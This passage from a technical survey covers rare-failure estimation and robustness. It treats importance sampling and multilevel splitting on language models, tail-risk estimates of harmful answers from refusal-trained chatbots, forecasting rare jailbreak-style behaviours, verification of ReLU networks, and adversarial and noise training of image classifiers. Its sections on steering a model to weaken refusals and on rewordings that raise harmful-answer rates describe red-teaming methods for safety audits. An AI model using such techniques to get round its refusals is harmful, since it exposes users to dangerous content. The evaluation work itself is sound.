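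Wu and Hilton built a benchmark for methods meant to estimate small probabilities better than plain sampling does. They used three small transformers, the kind of network behind modern language models, with one, two and four layers. The task was to estimate how often a particular token would be the model's top prediction for the next token, given random strings of tokens as input. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on 2³² inputs, about 4.3 billion, and kept target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. They then allowed each estimation method roughly 65,000 runs of the model, too few for plain sampling to produce most of these tokens even once.

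Two of their methods use importance sampling. The tester draws inputs from an altered distribution in which the rare output is more common, then corrects for the alteration. If an input is 1,000 times as likely under the altered distribution as under the original, it counts as one thousandth of a hit. In symbols,

μ = average over inputs x drawn from q of [p(x)/q(x)] × [1 if x gives the rare output, otherwise 0]

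where p is the original distribution and q the altered one. One method uses gradients to favour tokens that raise the target's score, treating each position in the text separately. The other walks through the space of texts, replacing one token at a time, and so can find combinations of tokens that work only together.

The other two methods estimate the probability of the output without searching for inputs that cause it. The simpler one fits a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the top score, and uses the curve to calculate the probability that the gap closes. The second records the model's internal numbers just before the final step and splits each record into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,000 real records into 4.3 billion artificial ones. Its estimate is the share of these that produce the target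 token. This estimate is accurate only if the two parts are independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated.

On the four-layer model, the random walk did best, with estimates typically off by a factor of about 5. The position-by-position method was off by a factor of about 7.5, the recombination method by 9 and the bell curve by 12. Guessing the same probability for every token, which stands in for plain sampling, was off by a factor of 14. These factors are converted from Wu and Hilton's squared logarithmic errors.

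These figures somewhat overstate how well all the methods work. Many raw estimates were exactly zero, and Wu and Hilton adjusted them with a curve fitted to the known true probabilities of other tokens. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody would have those true probabilities in practice.

Wu and Hilton remain interested in the methods that don't search for inputs, despite their worse scores, because importance sampling fails whenever errors are hard to find. Their example is a model that computes SHA-256, a standard cryptographic scrambling function. Finding an input that produces a chosen output is infeasible, but treating the function as random gives an estimate of that output's probability. The same reasoning applies to errors that can't be found by following a gradient, including planted ones. So far, though,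 the recombination method levels off below the accuracy of importance sampling, even with many more samples, because its independence assumption is wrong.

Parulekar and Liu applied multilevel splitting to the same benchmark. Text can't change by small amounts, so they varied the model's 512 internal numbers instead, after fitting a distribution to the values that real inputs produce. They used the target token's lead over its closest rival in place of the classifier's lead. Their estimates were centred closer to the truth than those of the recombination method, which were too high, especially for the rarest tokens. But their estimates were also more scattered from token to token, and some were serious underestimates. When the scoring penalised a factor-of-ten error about equally in either direction, splitting scored better on the one-layer and four-layer models and about the same on the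 two-layer one. When the scoring penalised underestimates much more heavily, as a safety audit might, the recombination method scored better because its estimates tended to be high.

Splitting on internal numbers may reach values that no text can produce, so, unlike with images, a positive estimate doesn't come with an example of the failure. Parulekar and Liu describe their results as diagnostic evidence and note that nobody has tested the method on models of modern size.

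### When the model's answers are random too

Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get a safe answer a thousand times and a harmful one the next. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested 313 harmful requests on five models trained to refuse them. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next word, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. With 10,000 sampled answers per request, 74% of the requests drew at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the most cautious model in the test, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

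Angell and colleagues estimate the probability of a harmful answer by importance sampling. They make an unsafe version of the model by adding a fixed list of numbers to its internal values, which weakens its tendency to refuse. They sample from a blend of the two versions, use another model to judge which answers are harmful, and weight each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to give it. This method matched the results of plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 10⁻⁴.

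Some of the estimates are as low as 5 × 10⁻¹². The comparison runs can't confirm estimates that small, because they had only 10,000 samples per request and, by the rule of three, can't distinguish rates below about 3 × 10⁻⁴ from zero. The method also needs the model's weights, and any mistakes the judge makes carry over into the estimates.

A model that rarely gives a harmful answer to one request may do so much more often when the request is reworded. In a further experiment, Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to defeat the safeguards. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from Phi-4 was 9.3 × 10⁻⁷. For a rewording with practically the same meaning, it was 0.19, about 200,000 times as high.

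### Forecasting from a small sample

A developer who has tested a thousand requests may want to know what the worst of the next hundred thousand will be like. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from the riskiest requests in the test. For each request they measure p, the probability that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour, and convert it to a score:

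ψ = −ln(−ln p)

Extreme value theory suggests that, for many distributions, the logarithm of the share of requests scoring above ψ falls linearly with ψ once ψ is high enough. Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test. To forecast the worst of n requests, they use the line to find the score that one in n requests should exceed, then convert that score back to a probability.

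This means −ln p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold. Suppose the line puts the worst request in a hundred at p = 10⁻⁶ and the worst in a thousand at p = 10⁻⁴. Then −ln p falls from 13.8 to 9.2, a factor of 1.5. The forecast for ten thousand requests is 9.2/1.5 = 6.1, or p ≈ 0.2%, and for a hundred thousand it is 4.1, or p ≈ 1.7%. A large deployment can therefore produce behaviour that was too rare to see in a small test.

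Jones and colleagues tried this on Anthropic's Claude models, using requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They tested 100 to 1,000 requests and used the results to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. To save computation, they mostly used the probability of one fixed harmful sentence as a stand-in for the probability of any harmful answer.

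The straight-line forecasts fell within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, but their average error was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by more than three powers of ten on average. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten. It also guessed too low, which is the dangerous kind of error, 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight-line method. On a smaller and more realistic set, where whole answers were sampled, the straight-line forecasts correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether some request would succeed more than half the time.

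The method assumes that future requests come from the same distribution as the test requests. Jones and colleagues say they did not study attackers who adapt. An attacker who learns from each failure does not draw the next request at random, so the straight line does not predict what that attacker will find. Even for ordinary use, extrapolating from a thousand test requests to a billion a day goes far beyond the three powers of ten they checked.

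### What a failed attack leaves open

A successful attack search puts an upper limit on r, but a failed search doesn't establish a lower limit. As Mu and Lim point out, accuracy under attack is therefore only an upper limit on the true adversarial score, and the gap between the two depends on the attack. If the attack is better at finding one classifier's errors than another's, the measured accuracies can rank the two classifiers in the wrong order. This is a particular risk when a developer trains a classifier against an attack and then tests it with the same attack.

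If a search around one image fails from 100 random starting points, then by the rule of three a tester can be 95% confident that this search succeeds from at most 3% of starting points. But a different search may still find an error, as happened with the ICLR defences that hid their slopes.

### How a verifier proves that no error exists

Only a proof can establish that r is greater than ε. Most verifiers work on networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU takes a weighted sum z of its inputs and returns z if z is positive, in which case the unit is on, and 0 otherwise, in which case it is off. Once we fix which units are on, the network is a linear function, and finding the smallest lead within the attacker's limit is a routine optimization problem, at least for a maximum-change limit. A network with h ReLUs has up to 2^h on-off patterns, and a proof has to cover every pattern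 that can occur within the limit.

Good verifiers avoid checking most patterns one by one. Suppose the attacker can move a single number x anywhere between −1 and 1, and the classifier's lead is

1.2 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

The crudest approach finds the range of each unit separately. Both range from 0 to 1, so the lead is at least 1.2 − 2 = −0.8. This bound is below zero, so it can't rule out an error, even though there is none here. The bound is too low because the calculation includes the case where both units equal 1, which no value of x produces.

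The verifier can now split the problem. If x is positive, the second unit is off and the lead is 1.2 − x, which never falls below 0.2. If x is negative, the first unit is off and the lead again never falls below 0.2, so the classifier is safe in both cases. Alternatively, the verifier can replace each unit with a sloping upper limit. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is never more than (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(−x) is never more than (1 − x)/2. Their sum is never more than 1, which shows without a split that the lead is at least 0.2. Verifiers for real networks combine the two methods by computing limits of this kind for every layer and splitting on a unit only where the limits are too loose.

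In the worst case, they still have to split an enormous number of times. Webb and colleagues cite a 2017 proof by Katz and colleagues that the verification problem is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for every network could also be used to solve a huge class of notoriously difficult puzzles quickly. One such puzzle, which can be built out of ReLUs, is to decide whether some choice of true and false satisfies every condition in a list, where a typical condition is "a or b or c". With 1 for true and 0 for false, ReLU(1 − a − b − c) is 0 if the condition holds and 1 if it fails. The sum ReLU(2a − 1) + ReLU(1 − 2a) equals 1 when a is 0 or 1 and is smaller in between, so it can be used to penalise values that are neither true nor false. A network can combine these terms so that its score reaches a certain level only if the puzzle has a solution. A method that could always tell quickly whether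 the network reaches that level would therefore also solve the puzzle quickly.

Checking a claimed error is easier, because the routine optimization finds the error when given the right pattern of on and off. The problem is therefore NP-complete, meaning that it is NP-hard and its solutions can be checked quickly. This result concerns the hardest networks of each size, and many actual networks are easier.

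The collision network that Webb and colleagues used has 19 ReLUs after its early layers, and these can be on or off in at most about 524,000 combinations. The image classifier they tested with two hidden layers of 256 units allows up to 2⁵¹² combinations, or about 10¹⁵⁴. In 2018 they wrote that exact verifiers could not handle common image networks with hundreds of inputs. Later verifiers handle larger networks, but in 2025 Mu and Lim still described verification as requiring too much computation for large models.

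Another kind of verifier needs less computation because it computes the sloping limits and never splits. The image is certainly safe if the limits keep the lead above zero; otherwise, the result is inconclusive. Webb and colleagues compared a verifier of this kind, by Wong and Kolter, with multilevel splitting on 50 handwritten digits and a small convolutional network. The share of images that the verifier certified is a lower bound on the share that are truly robust, and the share for which multilevel splitting found no errors is an upper bound. When each pixel could change by up to 0.1, the verifier ran out of memory on the network's early training stages, and at 0.2 and 0.3 it ran out at every stage. Multilevel splitting ran at all three sizes but couldn't certify any image as safe.

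### From single images to a whole distribution

A proof covers one image, one norm and one ε, but a deployed classifier receives images that nobody has in advance. So even a developer with a perfect verifier has to sample images to estimate how common safe ones are. If the verifier proves all 50 images in a random sample safe, the rule of three gives a 95% confidence upper bound of about 6% on the share of images from that source that are unsafe.

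Noise robustness raises the same issue both within each image and across images. One common guarantee covers, with a given confidence, the share of images whose noise error rate μ is below some tolerance. Mu and Lim object that this stacks probabilities on top of one another and requires the tester to justify two arbitrary thresholds. They propose a single figure, tower robustness, with an exact statistical test. It is named after the tower law of probability, by which an average of averages equals the overall average. The average of μ over all images is therefore the probability that a random disturbance of a random image causes an error. A tester can draw a fresh image for every trial, disturb it once and apply the rule of three, so 3,000 trials without an error bound the overall rate at 0.1%.

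A single error rate is easier to interpret but doesn't show how the errors are spread across images. A rate of 0.1% could mean that the model misclassifies every image under one disturbance in a thousand, or that it misclassifies one image in a thousand under every disturbance. In either case, an attacker might succeed on all of the images or on hardly any.

A tester also seldom knows which noise the classifier will meet in use. Wang and colleagues use a small network to generate the noise for each image from a mixture of bell curves, adjusted to cause as many errors as possible within the attacker's limit. They report lower robustness than with the usual fixed noise on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. As the permitted noise becomes more concentrated, this kind of test turns into a search for attacks, and like other such searches, it overstates robustness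 if it misses the worst noise.

None of these proposals extends a proof of robustness to attack beyond the tested images to all images the classifier might receive. The four basic tests compare as follows.

| Test | Question | Cost | What a pass means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | How often does this noise cause an error? | 3/μ clean samples to bound the rate at μ | μ is at most 3/N, with 95% confidence |
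| Multilevel splitting | How often, when errors are too rare to sample? | About 10⁷ classifications for each factor of ten, at Webb and colleagues' settings | μ is probably below the chosen minimum, if the lead shrinks gradually towards errors |
| Attack search | Can this search find an error within ε? | From one gradient calculation to many thousands per image | This search found nothing, and r is still unknown |
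| Formal proof | Is there any error within ε? | Up to exponential in the number of ReLUs | r is greater than ε for this image and norm |

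## What it takes to train against each kind of failure

A developer can train a network against random noise by showing it noisy images. Training it against attack requires attacking it throughout training, which typically takes about ten times as much computation. Robustness to attack can also require more data and a larger network, and it usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images. Some researchers have therefore proposed a goal between robustness to noise and robustness to attack, which tolerates errors in a small share of each image's neighbourhood.

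### The two procedures

At each step of ordinary training, the developer runs a small batch of images forward through the network and computes the loss, which is high when the network assigns the correct label a low probability. Backpropagation then works backward through the network to find how each weight affects the loss, and the developer adjusts the weights to lower it. Each image requires one forward and one backward pass.

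Noise augmentation changes only the input:

1. Draw a new random disturbance v for each image x in the batch.
2. Run x + v forward and compute the loss, using the label of x.
3. Run backward and update the weights.

This still takes one forward and one backward pass, because drawing random numbers costs almost nothing.

Adversarial training searches for a bad disturbance before each update:

1. Start from x, or from a random point within ε of it.
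2. Take one step of projected gradient descent towards a higher loss, which needs one forward and one backward pass.
3. Repeat step 2 until it has run K times.
4. Run the final image forward and backward, and update the weights.

With K = 10, a common choice, each image requires 11 forward and 11 backward passes. The developer can't reuse old attacks for long, because the network misclassifies different inputs as its weights change.

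The search only approximates the worst disturbance, and cutting it short is risky. A one-step attack needs only two forward and two backward passes per image. Robey and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on such attacks with a limit of 8/255, and it labelled 43.50% of test images correctly under a multi-step attack, compared with 47.07% for a network trained on multi-step attacks. But when Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, trained a ResNet-18 on one-step attacks, it labelled 87.16% of clean images correctly and 0.01% under a multi-step attack. It had learned to make the one-step search miss its errors, which were still within the allowed limit.

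### Does noise training help against attacks?

Sutton and colleagues found that training with random noise hardly improves robustness to deliberate attack. They retrained their networks for nine pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, adding uniform noise to every coordinate during training, and repeated their attack with the same maximum length of 5. The table shows averages over the nine pairs.

| Training noise per coordinate | Accuracy on clean test images | Attack succeeded | Average length of successful attacks |
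|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.3% | 90.0% | 0.91 |
| Up to 0.1 | 92.3% | 94.2% | 0.51 |
| Up to 0.5 | 88.6% | 93.3% | 0.82 |
| Up to 1 | 84.1% | 90.2% | 1.01 |

The heaviest noise, which could turn a black pixel white, lowered accuracy by nine percentage points and did not change the attack's success rate. The slightly longer attacks in the last row may not be a real improvement, because Sutton and colleagues attacked only images that the network had labelled correctly. A less accurate network mislabels more of the borderline images, which are the easiest to attack, so fewer of them are included in the average.

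The flat-boundary formula suggests why training with faint noise achieves so little. Noise of up to 0.1 per coordinate has a standard deviation of 0.058, so it crosses a boundary 0.13 away only 1% of the time. The attacks on the ordinary networks already had an average length of 0.91, so for most images the noise would rarely have crossed the boundary, and training on it would have done little to move the boundary.

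Ford and colleagues report more positive results. In their experiments, noise augmentation moderately improved robustness to attack, and adversarial training improved robustness to many kinds of random corruption. Both methods increased the amount of noise a typical image could withstand and the distance from the image to its nearest known error. Noise augmentation increased noise tolerance more, while adversarial training increased the distance more.

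A difference in procedure may explain part of the disagreement. For each training image, Ford and colleagues drew a new noise scale σ between zero and a maximum, so the network also trained on faint noise. Sutton and colleagues always used the same scale, and in 3,072 dimensions nearly all such noise has the same length, so their networks never trained on anything close to a clean image. Their attack success rate is also a coarse measure, since it counts any successful attack up to length 5.

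Ford and colleagues also tested CIFAR-10 networks on a benchmark of common image corruptions, with these results:

| Training | Accuracy over all corruptions | Impulse noise | Gaussian blur | Changed contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.3% | 53.3% | 75.3% | 92.2% |
| Noise, σ up to 0.1 | 81.2% | 81.5% | 74.2% | 58.9% |
| Adversarial | 80.9% | 68.8% | 82.1% | 77.0% |

Noise augmentation gave a slightly better overall score than adversarial training, with a small fraction of the computation. But both methods made networks worse at handling changes in contrast. At the most severe contrast change, accuracy was 86% with ordinary training, 55% with adversarial training and 19% with noise augmentation.

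### Why attacks demand more data

Noise augmentation can make unlimited noisy copies of the training photographs, but it adds no new photographs. Ford and colleagues trained a network with noise of σ = 0.15 until it labelled 99.9% of noisy training images correctly, but it labelled only 77.5% of noisy test images correctly. At σ = 0.25 the figures were 99.4% and 62.2%. They compare this gap to an earlier finding in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) that networks trained to resist attacks on their training images often fail to resist attacks on new ones.

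Schmidt and colleagues use a simple model to explain the need for data. Two classes form Gaussian clouds in n dimensions, one centred on θ and the other on −θ. Suppose n = 10,000, every coordinate of θ is either 1 or −1, and the clouds have a standard deviation of 6 in each coordinate. A single coordinate then carries almost no information about the class, but all 10,000 together carry a lot.

The learner gets one labelled example, flips its sign if it belongs to the second class, and uses the result, w, as its estimate of θ. It assigns a new input x to the first class if w·x is positive. For inputs from that class, w·x averages about 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 3,650, so one example is enough to get the error rate down to Φ(−2.74), or 0.3%.

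Now an attacker may change each coordinate by up to 0.5. Each coordinate of the estimate w is 1 or −1 plus an error with a standard deviation of 6, so w is very rough, and the average absolute size of its coordinates is about 4.85. The attacker pushes every input coordinate against the sign of the matching coordinate of w, which lowers the total by 0.5 × 4.85 × 10,000 ≈ 24,300, from 10,000 to about −14,300. The classifier then fails on practically every input. Random changes of up to 0.5 per coordinate nearly cancel out and leave the error rate at 0.3%, so noise robustness needs no extra data in this example.

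More examples help because averaging them reduces the errors in w. With 16 examples, the average size of w's coordinates falls to about 1.45, the attack removes only about 7,300 of the 10,000, and the error rate under attack is 0.6%.

In general, the attack succeeds until there are on the order of ε²σ² examples, where σ is the standard deviation of the clouds. For the ordinary task to stay equally easy to learn from one example as n grows, σ² must grow in proportion to √n. The number of examples needed for robustness therefore also grows like √n. Schmidt and colleagues prove that, in this model, no other learning method can reduce that number by much more than a logarithmic factor.

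The number of extra examples needed depends on the data and on the attacker's limit. In a second model by Schmidt and colleagues, every coordinate is 1 or −1. A classifier that first rounds each coordinate to the nearer of the two values undoes any change smaller than 1, so it needs no extra examples. The handwritten-digit network that Ford and colleagues studied had learned a similar method.

In other problems, no finite number of examples is enough to pick a robust classifier from a given class, even though the class is easy to learn from in the ordinary sense. Robey and colleagues cite a 2019 proof of this by Montasser and colleagues, who also proved that a learner allowed to build a classifier outside the class needs only finitely many examples whenever the ordinary problem is learnable.

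### Why attacks may demand larger networks

A network resists attack more easily if its output changes slowly as the input changes. Its steepness, or Lipschitz constant, is the largest change in output per unit of distance. In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, Bubeck and Sellke proved in 2021 that a network with p parameters that fits N training examples in n dimensions has a steepness of at least about

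√(Nn/p)

Roughly N parameters can be enough to fit N examples, but a network needs about n times as many to fit them with a gentle slope, where n is the number of input dimensions. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, Nn is about 154 million, while a ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters.

The law assumes that the labels contain some randomness that the network fits anyway, that the network depends reasonably smoothly on its parameters, and that the data is concentrated in the sense used for the concentric spheres. Photographs may well fail the last condition, given how little concentration Prescott and colleagues found in CIFAR-10. If the law holds with the dimension of the data surface in place of n, and that dimension is about 20, the requirement drops to about a million parameters, which a ResNet-18 easily meets.

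Size is also not sufficient. ViT-Large has about 300 million parameters and still misclassified every attacked image in the *PRBench* tests. *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023), a set of lecture notes, concludes that robust training needs both a lot of data and a lot of parameters, but the law gives a minimum only for parameters.

Li, Jin and colleagues proved a harsher limit in 2022, in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*. They consider two well-separated classes, so a perfectly robust classifier exists. A ReLU network with roughly Nn parameters can resist attacks on its N training examples, where n is the input dimension. But for some data distributions, resisting attacks on new examples takes a number of parameters that grows exponentially with n, even if a flat boundary separates the classes.

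A flat boundary can classify data correctly even when a robust boundary for the same data has to be complicated. Suppose many data points are spread widely over a flat sheet, with each point of one class just above it and each point of the other just below. The sheet separates the classes, but an attacker can push any point through it. To stay well away from every point, a robust boundary has to bend down under the points above the sheet and up over the points below it. In n dimensions there is room for exponentially many such points, and a network of moderate size can't produce every pattern of bends.

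The theorem concerns the worst-case data distribution, and nobody has shown that photographs resemble it. Li and colleagues prove that if the data lie on a k-dimensional surface, the required size grows exponentially with k instead of n, which is a far smaller requirement when k is 20 and n is 3,072.

Neither theorem limits noise robustness in the same way, because a network can be very steep in one direction and random noise will hardly move the input in that direction.

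### How robust the best networks are

Networks trained against attack have improved since 2018, when Athalye and colleagues measured 47% accuracy for the best defence on CIFAR-10. RobustBench, a public ranking, tests such networks with AutoAttack at the same limit of 8/255. In 2023 Zekai Wang and colleagues reached about 71% on this test using 50 million generated training images, a thousand times as many as the CIFAR-10 training set contains. This progress fits the theory that robustness needs more data.

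Bartoldson and colleagues reached 74% accuracy under attack in 2024 after measuring how robustness depends on network size, data and computation. One of their smaller networks narrowly beat the previous record with 20% less training computation. Their formulas predict that accuracy under attack will level off near 90% however much computation developers add. From a small test, they estimated that people would also reach only about 90%, because some attacks of the permitted size change what the picture shows. Part of the remaining gap therefore comes from the benchmark, which treats the original label as correct even after such a change.

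Smaller networks trained without generated data remain much weaker. In the 2026 experiments of Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, six forms of multi-step adversarial training gave a ResNet-18 between 41% and 51% accuracy under a multi-step attack on CIFAR-10, and between 21% and 27% on CIFAR-100. Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images dropped from about 94% to between 79% and 83%.

### Ignoring the worst fraction of disturbances

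Robey and colleagues blame these costs on a few rare disturbances. Their alternative, probabilistically robust learning, sets a tolerance ρ and counts an image as a failure only if its noise error rate μ is above ρ. In symbols, training minimizes

P(μ(x) > ρ)

over images x drawn from the data. For losses other than right or wrong, the method replaces the maximum loss in the neighbourhood with the smallest number that the loss exceeds on at most a share ρ of disturbances. At ρ = 0 this number is the essential supremum.

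Robey and colleagues prove that this goal can be met with almost no loss of accuracy. For two Gaussian classes and disturbances drawn from a ball of radius ε, they compare the best linear classifier for this goal with the best ordinary classifier. The difference in error rate shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for any fixed ρ above zero, but doesn't shrink at ρ = 0.

This goal takes little to meet because of the same geometry that hides errors from random sampling. With ρ = 1%, noise from the ball may cross the boundary 1% of the time, so a flat boundary only has to be about 2.33ε/√n away from an image. In 3,072 dimensions that is 0.042ε. An attacker with a limit of ε could cross a boundary 24 times as far away.

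Their sample-complexity result has a similar explanation. For any tolerance ρ₀ below one half, they construct a class of classifiers in which finding a fully robust one takes about log₂(1/ρ₀) examples. If the learner may ignore a share ρ₀ of disturbances, a constant number is enough, as in ordinary learning.

A construction of this kind starts with m inputs and divides the neighbourhood of each into 2^m equal slots. Each subset of the inputs has its own classifier and its own slot, and the classifier makes errors only in that slot around the inputs in its subset. To find a classifier that is safe on the inputs that occur, the learner has to see a number of them that grows with m. But if the learner may ignore errors in a 2^−m share of each neighbourhood, every classifier is equally good, because its errors fill at most one slot around each input.

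The advantage is unlimited in principle, but it grows slowly. Even at ρ₀ = 10⁻²⁰, the logarithm is only about 66. Each tolerance also needs its own specially built class, so we can't infer from the result how much data training on photographs would require.

### The training algorithm and its results

A training procedure can't easily minimize P(μ(x) > ρ), because the result jumps between failure and success. Robey and colleagues therefore minimize the conditional value at risk, a quantity from finance. It is the average loss over the worst share ρ of disturbances:

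min over α of [α + (average amount by which the loss exceeds α)/ρ]

where disturbances with a loss below α count as zero excess. For each image, the algorithm

1. draws M noisy copies and computes their losses,
2. raises α if more than a share ρ of the losses are above it, and lowers it otherwise,
3. repeats both steps until they have run T times, and
4. updates the network's weights to reduce the losses that are above α.

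Suppose that 18 of 20 noisy copies have a loss of 0.1 and the other two have losses of 2 and 4. With ρ = 0.1, the original goal excludes the two bad copies and gives 0.1. The conditional value at risk is the average of those two losses, 3, so the algorithm trains on exactly the disturbances that the original goal excludes. Bungert and colleagues analyze the case where the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. The conditional value at risk for an image is then min(μ/ρ, 1), where μ is the share of disturbances that cause errors. Errors in half of the tolerated share therefore give a value of one half instead of zero, but errors of zero measure still give zero.

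Bungert and colleagues list settings of M = 20 and T = 5, which require 100 forward passes and up to 20 backward passes per image. If a backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, the total is roughly four times that of ten-step adversarial training. Robey and colleagues say their method takes considerably less computation than adversarial training, but this count doesn't support that claim. However, hardware can process the 20 copies in parallel, whereas the steps of an attack have to run one after another.

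Robey and colleagues report these results for CIFAR-10, with uniform noise and attacks of up to 8/255 per coordinate:

| Training | Clean images | Noisy copies | Images with at least 99% of noisy copies right | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.38% | 91.31% | 79.17% | 1.25% |
| Noise augmentation | 94.21% | 91.15% | 79.19% | 1.08% |
| Adversarial, multi-step | 84.38% | 84.15% | 82.32% | 47.07% |
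| Probabilistically robust | 93.82% | 93.77% | 88.55% | 0.71% |

The method kept nearly all the accuracy of ordinary training and was the most robust to random noise, but it gave little protection against deliberate attack. On handwritten digits, its accuracy under attack was 26.03%, compared with 94.45% for adversarial training.

They also report that lowering ρ makes a network more robust to attack, and that the method therefore spans the range from average to worst case. Twenty random copies are a poor basis for that claim, because the chance that even one of them falls among the worst 1% of disturbances is only 18%. When Bungert and colleagues reran the method on CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack was 1.99% at ρ = 0.5, 7.20% at 0.3, 0.19% at 0.1 and 0.24% at 0.01. On handwritten digits, accuracy under attack did rise steadily as ρ fell, but only to 10.76%.

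The rerun also casts doubt on the gains against noise. At the best of the four tolerances, 81.57% of images kept the right label on at least 99% of noisy copies. This is seven points below the original result and slightly below the original figure for adversarial training. Bungert and colleagues still interpret their results as supporting the method. They used the original code and published settings, but Robey and colleagues had tuned ρ, so the two results may not be fully comparable.

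### Wrong inputs that cost nothing

The original goal has a flaw, which Bungert and colleagues illustrated with a thin spike of errors. This goal does not penalize a misclassified input if the network gets at least a share 1 − ρ of the surrounding points right. A classifier can therefore get a perfect score while misclassifying every real input.

Their repair charges each image the larger of two amounts, its own loss and the conditional value at risk of its neighbourhood. For right-or-wrong losses and the original threshold, the total becomes

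ordinary error rate + P(the input is correctly labelled but μ > ρ)

This has the same form as the formula for adversarial risk, with "μ > ρ" in place of "lies within ε of the region with the other label". The extra term effectively penalizes the length of the decision boundary near the data.

Even the repaired goal can miss errors of zero measure around correctly labelled inputs. In an example adapted from Bungert and colleagues, all data lie at three points on a line. The points 0 and 0.9 have label A, with probabilities of 40% and 20%, and the point 2.5 has label B, with a probability of 40%. The attacker can move an input by less than 1. Since the neighbourhoods of 0.9 and 2.5 overlap, no classifier can protect both, and the best one leaves 0.9 unprotected, for an adversarial risk of 20%.

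A classifier that answers B between 1.5 and 3.5 and also at the single point 0.9 is optimal by the repaired goal as ρ approaches zero, because it gets only the point 0.9 wrong and random noise around 0 has zero probability of landing exactly there. But an attacker can move the input from 0 to 0.9, so the adversarial risk is 60%. Bungert and colleagues show that the problem disappears if the noise sometimes jumps to other data points nearby, because the isolated point then has positive probability and the error there counts toward the training goal.

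In practice, accuracy was about the same with and without the repair. Bungert and colleagues also made 100 noisy copies of every CIFAR-10 image that a trained network got wrong. For the vast majority of these images, the network got all 100 copies wrong too, but for some it got most of them right. Images of this second kind occurred with both the original goal and the repaired one, even though the repaired goal should have ruled them out. Bungert and colleagues attribute this to the small number of copies used in training.

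### Recent comparisons of the two goals

Adversarial training often gives good noise robustness as well. In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues compared 13 training methods and called this improvement a "free by-product" of training against attack. Someone who wants only noise robustness would still have to do adversarial training to get it this way.

Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir wanted more noise robustness than this by-product provides. Their method searches for attacked images by mixing random steps with steps along the slope of the loss. It then weights each attacked image in proportion to e^(−β × loss), so images with higher loss count for less. The table compares it with four other methods on CIFAR-10. MART is a form of adversarial training that emphasizes images the network misclassifies. AT-PR looks for the widest region of errors near an image instead of the single worst point.

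| Training of a ResNet-18 | Clean images | Multi-step attack | Noise, scale 0.1 | Noise, scale 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.75% | 0.00% | 49.82% | 16.36% |
| Adversarial, multi-step | 82.00% | 45.80% | 95.26% | 77.03% |
| MART | 78.56% | 51.30% | 94.26% | 78.29% |
| AT-PR | 80.33% | 40.58% | 95.25% | 78.22% |
| Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir | 82.44% | 32.53% | 95.53% | 80.62% |

Compared with ordinary adversarial training, the new method gained less than four points under the heavier noise and lost 13 under attack. For a larger network on CIFAR-100, it gained eight points under noise and lost seven under attack.

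It isn't clear that the weights caused the gains. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir suggest β = 0.001, at which an image with a loss of 10 counts only 1% less than one with a loss of zero. They also prove that, with the full weights and many attacked copies of each image, the update approaches the average over the original random noise, which is noise augmentation. With β = 0, the method trains on all attacked images equally, as adversarial training does. So β sets the balance between noise augmentation and adversarial training.

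The comparison leaves out noise augmentation, which would have needed the least compute of the alternatives. The noise scores exceed the clean accuracies, so they presumably cover only images that the network got right without noise. If so, the new method gets about 74% of all test images right at a noise scale of 0.15 (89.26% of 82.44%). Ford and colleagues got 77.5% with noise augmentation at σ = 0.15. They used a different network, and the noise scales may not match exactly, but a developer who cares only about noise should try noise augmentation before using the extra compute that attacks require.

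### When a small error region is acceptable

A tolerance ρ is reasonable when the disturbances are random, resemble the noise used in training, and are unrelated to where the network makes mistakes. Static from a camera sensor may meet these conditions. A developer who accepts an error on one noisy photograph in a thousand needlessly sacrifices accuracy and computation by forcing the network to be right on every possible pattern of static.

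The tolerance ρ has to be smaller the more images the network will classify. At ρ = 1%, a network that classifies a million noisy images could make 10,000 errors and still meet the goal on every image.

Even without an attacker, a network can face disturbances unlike its training noise. Ford and colleagues tested an ImageNet network that they had trained on Gaussian noise. It labelled 57% of images correctly when they added strong Gaussian noise in memory, but only 10% when they used published images with the same kind of noise, stored as compressed JPEG files. People can hardly see the difference. Compression changes images systematically, and it may often reach a region that Gaussian noise rarely reaches.

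When there is an attacker, μ no longer gives the probability of failure. An attacker who can follow the slope of the loss can find errors directly, and Robey and colleagues report an accuracy of only 0.71% under such an attack. An attacker who can only submit random noisy copies can still succeed by retrying. If errors fill 1% of an image's neighbourhood, 300 attempts give a 95% chance of hitting one.

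## Averaging over noise to guarantee robustness to attack

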